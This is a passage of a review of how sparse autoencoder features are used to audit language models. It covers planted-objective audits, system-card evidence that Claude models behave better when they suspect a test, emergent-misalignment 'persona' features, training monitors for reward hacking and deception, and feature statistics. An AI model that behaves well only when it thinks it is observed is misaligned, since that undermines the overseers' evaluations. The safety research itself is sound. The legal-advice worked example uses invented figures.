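AuditBench, the secret-knowledge experiments and the later sandbagging analysis all used existing dictionaries. The benefits they report were mostly smaller than those of prompting methods that don't need an autoencoder, even before counting the work of training one. Someone auditing a new model under a deadline would do better to start with generated prompts, or to run more agents in parallel. A developer that already has a dictionary can add its features to an audit with little extra work, as long as the auditors treat them as leads. Training a dictionary is easier to justify if it will be used on many versions of the same model, though it may lack features for whatever the later training added.

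Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to spread the cost over models from different developers. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models together and label it once. To audit a fifth model, they run the same text through all five and fit a decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$ from the shared features $z$. They then train a separate autoencoder on what the prediction misses:

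$$r = h - Dz$$

Its features should describe what the new model represents and the four reference models don't.

They planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These included promoting an invented dessert brand and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Over three seeds for each model, the planted objective's feature always ranked first in the separate autoencoder. On Mistral, neither an ordinary autoencoder nor a crosscoder trained for the comparison ranked it first. Intervening on the separate autoencoder's features stopped the planted behaviour in all six combinations of model and objective, without affecting matched controls.

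This is the clearest success for features on planted flaws, although it comes from six runs and some of the objectives were very conspicuous. A few questions about desserts might expose the first objective, so comparing the atlas with the prompting methods from AuditBench would better show how much it helps an auditor. An auditor would also have to recognise the top feature as a flaw, which the AuditBench agent often failed to do.

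The atlas saves less work than it seems to, because the planted objectives turned up in the part that an auditor has to train, label and check again for every new model. Most of what the atlas marks as unusual in that part must be ordinary differences between models, because the shared features left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained before anyone had planted an objective. Any of these differences could give an auditor a false lead.

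## What have features revealed in models whose flaws were not planted?

Developers also use features to study models they are about to release and models that have developed unintended flaws. These are the models and flaws that matter in practice, but there is no known answer to check the findings against. Developers also choose which features to report after seeing the results, and outsiders usually can't repeat the work because they don't have the autoencoder. A finding is most convincing when it led to a further test that could have contradicted it.

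### Does Claude behave well because it suspects a test?

When testers tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave, it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. This is worrying because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model in September 2025, uses features to investigate this behavior.

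Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through its later training. It then compared an early version with the final one and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. On honeypots, which are invented scenarios that offer a chance to do something wrong, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most. Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts in this case, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the rise. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and AI safety rose on other misconduct tests. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

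The ranking alone is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise tests. The top-ten lists also include features for colons in JSON files, C# code and Japanese characters. Staff picked four features that fitted their suspicion and labelled them by hand.

As a stronger test, Anthropic then steered the model against these four features, six others found by less systematic searches, and four directions made without the autoencoder. One of those directions is the difference between the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario". The table shows the results for the final model.

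| Test | Voiced suspicion, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering along any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. Ten random features, steered at the same strength, reduced voiced suspicion by less and produced no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that just any large edit would have had the same effect, although features active on these prompts would have been a stricter control. Anthropic tuned the steering strength to get the largest effects it could without garbling the output, so the percentages don't measure how much the model's suspicion matters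 in normal use.

It is also unclear what the steering removed. A feature for suspicious content might help a model notice real fraud as well as tests, so suppressing it could make the model misbehave either because it no longer suspects a test or because it no longer recognises fraud. Anthropic accepts that its directions might mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though it considers this less likely. In one case, the steered model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy, so it had recognised the problem. Researchers could investigate further by checking whether the same steering makes the model worse at spotting real phishing emails.

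Anthropic also tested whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering. It used the early version of the model, because the final version voiced suspicion too often for a useful comparison, and sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features separated misaligned from acceptable ones only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when Anthropic used activations from the prompt alone. The features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaved in some responses but not others.

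Methods without an autoencoder pointed the same way. In longer automated audits, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour when suppressed. One was the "fake or suspicious content" feature, and the other was the fictional-scenario direction, which needs only two sentences. Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between the model and an older one by changing the score of each possible next token:

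$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

If a token's score was 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 3 in the amplified model. Suspicion appeared more often in the amplified model's responses, and often sooner. Features were one of several sources of evidence about a habit that was already obvious from the model's responses. They added some evidence that suspicion might affect behaviour even when the responses don't mention it.

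Anthropic concludes from this finding that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and the card calls for more realistic ones. Anthropic still describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, partly because even with the most effective steering, it took fewer misaligned actions on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took them about 11% of the time.

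### What later system cards use

In February 2026, Anthropic listed sparse autoencoder features among its practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles and attribution graphs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and an attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's finding that suppressing recognition of tests modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or asking whether something is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, which would protect it in real use too. thezvi suggests that it shouldn't be hard to test which is right. For the later Opus 4.7, according to All Things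 How, suppression increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models.

Anthropic also used features to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary with features such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find the features that affected the output. A companion summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and looked for features related to reward hacking, deception, distress and recognition of tests. The system's flags are useful as leads because someone can read the flagged transcripts, but finding few flags is poor evidence that training went well.

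By November 2026, Anthropic was also reporting a score that doesn't depend on any named feature. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it works for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

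The scoring rules don't limit "readouts" to sparse autoencoders, so the readouts could also come from newer tools such as natural-language autoencoders. Machine Herald (2026) reports that these reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variance in tests on three Claude models. Anthropic has clearly adopted other methods since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't show that it has abandoned sparse autoencoders.

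cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because the judge's score doesn't come from an intervention. For all its problems, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed that question more directly.

There is little sign that feature findings have changed Anthropic's overall risk ratings. The Opus 4.8 card, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, kept the rating at "very low", the same as for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised it to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything found in the model's activations. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability as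 one source of evidence alongside training monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests.

### Bad training data and "persona" features

OpenAI has used features to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the original case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers chose the bad data but didn't teach the wider misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour is closer to a natural flaw than the flaws planted in auditing games are.

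*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which OpenAI first released in June 2025, compares models before and after such training. It first selects the features whose activations changed most, because steering with every feature would take too much compute. It then steers with each selected feature while a language model grades the responses. Several of the features that passed both steps seemed to represent badly behaved characters. One, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly, and the paper reports that it can also predict whether a model will be misaligned. The feature would need testing on harmless models, such as one trained to write dialogue for villains, to measure its false-alarm rate.

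A model can also go wrong because a useful feature becomes less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models was associated with the ordinary helpful assistant. Raising its activation again brought their misalignment score below 1%, a stronger effect than any other tested feature had. Someone who looked only for newly active "bad" features would have missed it.

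Reading the model's written reasoning is a simpler way to look for such a persona. OpenAI found this useful too, but points out that it doesn't work for models that write no reasoning and may stop working for those that do.

### Tracing a bad answer to features

Instead of ranking features by how much they changed in training, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from the bad answers. They collect pairs of answers that one model gave to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer, they estimate how much a feature's direction $d_i$ contributed:

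$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's activations on a token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is their average over many other prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. If $g \cdot d_i$ is −0.5 and the activations are 3 above average along $d_i$, the estimated contribution is 1.5. A second direction with a gradient of −2 would be a good choice for steering, because it could do more to make the answer likely. But if the activations are exactly average in that direction, its contribution is zero and it doesn't explain this answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the contributions over the prompt's tokens, subtract the result for the acceptable answer from that for the bad one, and average over all the pairs.

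They tested this on two models. The first had learned to give false health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They don't explain how the second model acquired its fault. They scored features using 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second, then steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring features. In both cases, more of these features could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than did so in a comparison set of the 100 features whose activations differed most from those of a well-behaved model. Their average effect was also larger, and many had effects outside the usual range for random features.

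The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments, but the steered outputs as provocative and incendiary. An auditor who saw only a label based on those texts would probably have ignored the feature.

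The formula uses a feature's direction but not its encoder, so a feature can score highly on a prompt where it never fired. The results therefore don't show that a feature's firing would warn of bad answers. The study also doesn't compare features with the average difference in activations between bad and acceptable answers, a direction that can be computed without an autoencoder. In AxBench, such differences worked better than features for steering. An autoencoder would still help by splitting the difference into parts that people can inspect.

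### Detecting personal data in service

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes features in everyday use, though they are used to detect personal data in users' messages, not faults in the model. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before its AI agents processed the messages. Goodfire passed the text through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers on each token's features. For privacy reasons, it trained them only on artificial examples, but the final test used real messages in English and Japanese.

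Goodfire reports that classifiers using features had higher recall on the real messages than those using raw activations. The comparison was fairly demanding, because Goodfire tried several types of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, and reported the best. It also tested probes that could combine information from several tokens, which the 113-dataset study had found to be a strong baseline.

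This contradicts what both Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found on unfamiliar text. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including its smaller dictionary, its focus on single tokens and the large amount of Japanese, which this Llama model doesn't officially support. A separate test on artificial data gives the last explanation some support, because features had an advantage in Japanese and mixed-language text but not in English alone.

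A fine-tuned model considerably smaller than Llama did as well as the features when a classifier had to mark exactly the right tokens, and better when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that new detectors are easy to add once the text is passing through Llama, and that the system costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a larger language model. Both points apply equally to detectors that use raw activations. Goodfire also says that its classifier had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when it asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, which is a good argument for reading activations, with or without an autoencoder.

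These are a company's claims about its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks on which features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Goodfire says the features its classifier relies on are easy to interpret, which could help users spot misleading patterns, but it doesn't report those results.

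## How can a user decide which features to trust?

A dictionary has far more features than anyone can check one by one, so users search it for a feature that fits their purpose. With so many candidates, some can seem to fit by chance. Suppose none of the 65,536 features in a dictionary is related to whether a conversation asks for legal advice. Testing each one at the 1% significance level would still produce about 655 false positives, and the strongest of these would look impressive.

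### Testing thousands of features at once

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which again requires a p-value below about 0.0000008. It keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5% however the features are related, but it is too strict when many of them are near-duplicates. If the 65,536 features behaved like 10,000 independent ones, dividing by 10,000 would be enough, but nobody knows the right number.

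Many users would accept a few false findings in a long list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings, called the false discovery rate. It ranks the $m$ p-values and finds the largest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{q\,i}{m}$$

where $q$ is the share the user will accept, then keeps every feature up to that rank. With $q$ at 5% and 100 findings, the threshold is 100 times looser than Bonferroni's. *VFUSE* (2026) used this procedure on 12,288 features of a protein model to find those linked to virulence. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To cover every kind, a user with 65,536 features would have to make $q$ about 12 times smaller.

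Features can also be correlated, which no threshold can fix. For example, a feature for landlords may pass any of these tests because it fires mostly in requests for legal advice, yet add nothing to what a feature for legal questions already detects.

A large dataset can also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 100,000 documents in each of two groups, a feature that fires on 10.7% of one and 10% of the other passes even the Bonferroni threshold. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) therefore adds two requirements to a strict false discovery rate. The log odds ratio must exceed 1 (odds about 2.7 times as high, if the logarithm is natural), and the feature must fire in at least 5% of the positive sequences.

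Splitting the data avoids most of the correction for multiple testing. A user can search for features on half of the labelled examples, then test only the best one on the other half. This is a single test, so an ordinary 5% threshold is enough. Testing the best 20 would require a threshold of 0.25% for each feature.

### Comparing features with decoys

Model-X knockoffs address the landlord problem by asking whether a feature adds anything beyond the other features. The method has three steps:

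1. Make a decoy for every feature without looking at the labels. The decoys must have the same relationships with one another and with the other features as the originals do, so that swapping a feature with its decoy would leave the overall statistics unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the features and decoys together, and subtract the size of each decoy's coefficient from that of its original. Call the result $W_j$.
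3. Keep the features with $W_j$ of at least $\tau$, where

$$\tau = \min\left\{t : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\}$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its decoy by a given amount as above it, so the number of features that score far below their decoys estimates how many score far above them by chance. If 40 features score at least 0.2 above their decoys and three score at least 0.2 below, the estimated share of false findings among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The landlord feature's decoy is also correlated with the legal feature, so the landlord feature has no advantage over its decoy unless it carries information that the legal feature lacks.

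*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The reader model was Pythia-70M, with a dictionary of 32,768 features. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q$ at 10%, the procedure selected 129 of them.

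The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same averages and correlations as the features. Real features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked features fired on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian decoy is almost never zero. Swapping a feature with its decoy would therefore be easy to notice, so the 10% limit is only approximate. The limit is also an average over repeated use of the method, so the true share in this set of 129 could be higher.

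Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold when its effect is weak or when another feature carries the same information. The experiment also left out more than 98% of the dictionary, including the rare features that someone looking for an unusual fault would need. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how accurate the model would be on new text.

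### Stopping early

Ablating a feature on many prompts takes time, so a researcher might check the results after each batch and stop once they are significant. With an ordinary test, checking at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to roughly 19%. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) describes the same flaw in language-model evaluations that keep updating a confidence interval and stop once it is narrow enough.

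Anytime-valid tests allow repeated checking and work like a series of fair bets. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature and a control on each prompt and bets that the feature will have the larger effect. A stake of 1 grows by half after each win and shrinks by half after each loss. If the feature is no more important than the control, the researcher wins at most half the time, so the stake isn't expected to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks. Eight wins in a row would bring the stake to 25.6, and the researcher could stop there.

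In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera builds such a test from paired ablations and combines it with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that works under any correlation between features. To report $k$ of 89 candidates at a 5% false discovery rate, each of the $k$ must reach a stake of $89/(0.05k)$. A single finding would need a stake of 1,780, while six findings would each need 297, which takes 15 straight wins at the odds above.

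Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The procedure selected six, and five of these already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with Gaussian decoys selected none. This may not be evidence against the decoys, because the threshold rule above selects either no features or at least 20 when $q$ is 5%. If Khera used that rule at that level, it could not have selected just six real features. The two methods also test different things, since knockoffs test for association and ablation tests for an effect on the model.

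*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses similar methods to put confidence limits on intervention experiments more generally. Versions of these methods based on betting needed 10 to 30 times less testing than simpler ones. The paper also found that some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support.

### Can benchmark scores pick the autoencoder?

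A user may also have to choose between several autoencoders before looking at any feature, and the usual guide is SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran its tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The table shows how large a difference between two single runs must be to be unlikely to arise by chance. SCR measures whether ablating features removes a misleading association from a classifier, and TPP measures whether ablating the features for one class damages only that class's classifier.

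| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Best single feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, which have worse problems than noise. With 500 features, both scores fell as training continued, which would suggest that training makes autoencoders worse. Chanin also tested the scores on artificial data with known features, where SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting.

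The 113-dataset score was the most reliable, but even it was poor at separating similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Small differences on SAEBench are therefore a poor reason to prefer one autoencoder over a similar one.

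Reconstruction can be measured precisely, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin also co-wrote, packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with related features grouped into families. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose active features one at a time, had the best reconstructions but recovered the true features badly. When the researchers packed the features more tightly, matching pursuit's reconstructions improved further, but it recovered the true features less well.

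Artificial data is limited because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related, and some features may not be single directions. The results are more convincing as a warning about reconstruction than as a ranking of autoencoder designs for a particular language model.

A different approach is to ask whether the whole reconstruction can stand in for the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a limit on the original model's average loss:

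$$R(M) \le R(\hat{M}) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(\hat{M})$ is the loss when the model runs on the reconstruction, using only features that appeared in an earlier calibration text. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the calibration text, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full version adds margins for sampling error. The autoencoder and the list of features must be fixed before the test, and the test texts must be independent samples from the same kind of text. The loss must also be bounded, so the researchers mix the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess.

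They call a layer certified if the limit is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layer 30, the three terms add up to 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.17 bits. At layer 16 they add up to 17.05, so no amount of test data could certify it. The tested layers from 20 to 30 passed with between 10,000 and 450,000 test sequences, but none from 4 to 16 did. Some of the failures at earlier layers may come from how the researchers limited the number of active features, which didn't necessarily match how each autoencoder was trained.

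The bar for certification is low. Layer 20 passed even though the model running on the reconstruction predicted the same most likely next token as the original only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the figure was 67%. A user would learn more from these percentages than from the certificate, but neither shows whether any individual feature is labeled correctly.

### Checking one feature

Suppose someone wants to select legal-advice conversations from a large chat collection to train a model, and finds a feature labelled "requests for legal advice". The results for this feature are invented.

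A user should first write down what the feature is supposed to do and what result would count as failure. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud recommends registering such a prediction before the test data exist. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* also fixes its rules in advance and calls a feature a "candidate" until it has passed tests on separate data.

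The user next tests the feature on fresh labelled cases that were found without using it. Tian and colleagues showed that a user can't tell from the examples behind a feature's label how often the feature misses similar text. The user has a language model label 10,000 random conversations, checks a sample of its decisions, and sets half of the conversations aside for training a probe. The other half contains 100 requests for legal advice. The feature fires on 65 of them and on 74 of the other 4,900 conversations. With only 100 cases, the true recall could be from about 55% to 74%.

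Suppose a user is checking a feature labelled "requests for legal advice". Random conversations rarely include near misses, such as a discussion of a court case by someone who doesn't need advice. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that labels tend to be too broad and that negative examples similar to the positive ones expose this better than random ones. The user therefore collects 100 conversations that discuss law without asking for advice, and the feature fires on 61. It fires on only 9 of 40 requests for legal advice that avoid legal vocabulary, such as "My landlord kept my deposit, what can I do?" The feature evidently tracks legal language rather than requests for advice, so the user changes its label.

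The user then looks for the feature in a dictionary trained from a second seed, since even well-labelled features can fail to reappear. They compare both the directions of the two features and the conversations on which they fire, because Bal found features that matched a concept's direction but never fired on the concept. The second feature fires on 60 of the 100 requests, including 53 that the first also fires on. This overlap is reassuring, and the user can find 72 of the requests by selecting conversations where either feature fires.

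The user can next compare the feature with simple baselines, because labelled examples are now available and linear probes have usually been better than single features at detecting known concepts. The table compares the methods on the same 5,000 conversations.

| Method (invented results) | Requests found, of 100 | Others flagged, of 4,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 65 | 74 | 47% |
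| Feature from either seed | 72 | 98 | 42% |
| Keyword search | 58 | 160 | 27% |
| Linear probe | 88 | 74 | 54% |

The user should select data with the probe, after testing it on the same near misses, and then have a language model remove the remaining false positives. To find out whether the selection improves the trained model, the user also has to train one model on the selected data and another on a random subset of the same size, and compare the two.

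This user can skip the intervention because selecting conversations doesn't depend on what the feature does inside the model. Claiming that the feature makes a model give legal advice would require the intervention. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how often a strong association comes with a specific effect. It trained autoencoders on two small Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature fired. This association test correctly rejected all 16 fake features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

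The researchers then ablated the features with the strongest associations on separate text. They counted a feature as supported if removing it made the linked token harder to predict and had a clearly smaller effect elsewhere. This was true of 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active. The association was therefore informative, but the test did not confirm it for most features. Some of the unconfirmed features may still matter, since other features can make up for the loss of one.

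To test the legal feature, the user would ablate it on prompts where the model gives legal advice, then separately ablate an equally active feature about something else as a control. Suppose the model gives legal advice on 140 of 200 prompts normally, on 133 without the legal feature and on 135 without the control. The user would have no good evidence that the legal feature causes the advice, even though it fires on most requests for it. Guo and colleagues' gradient estimate can help the user decide which features to test first.
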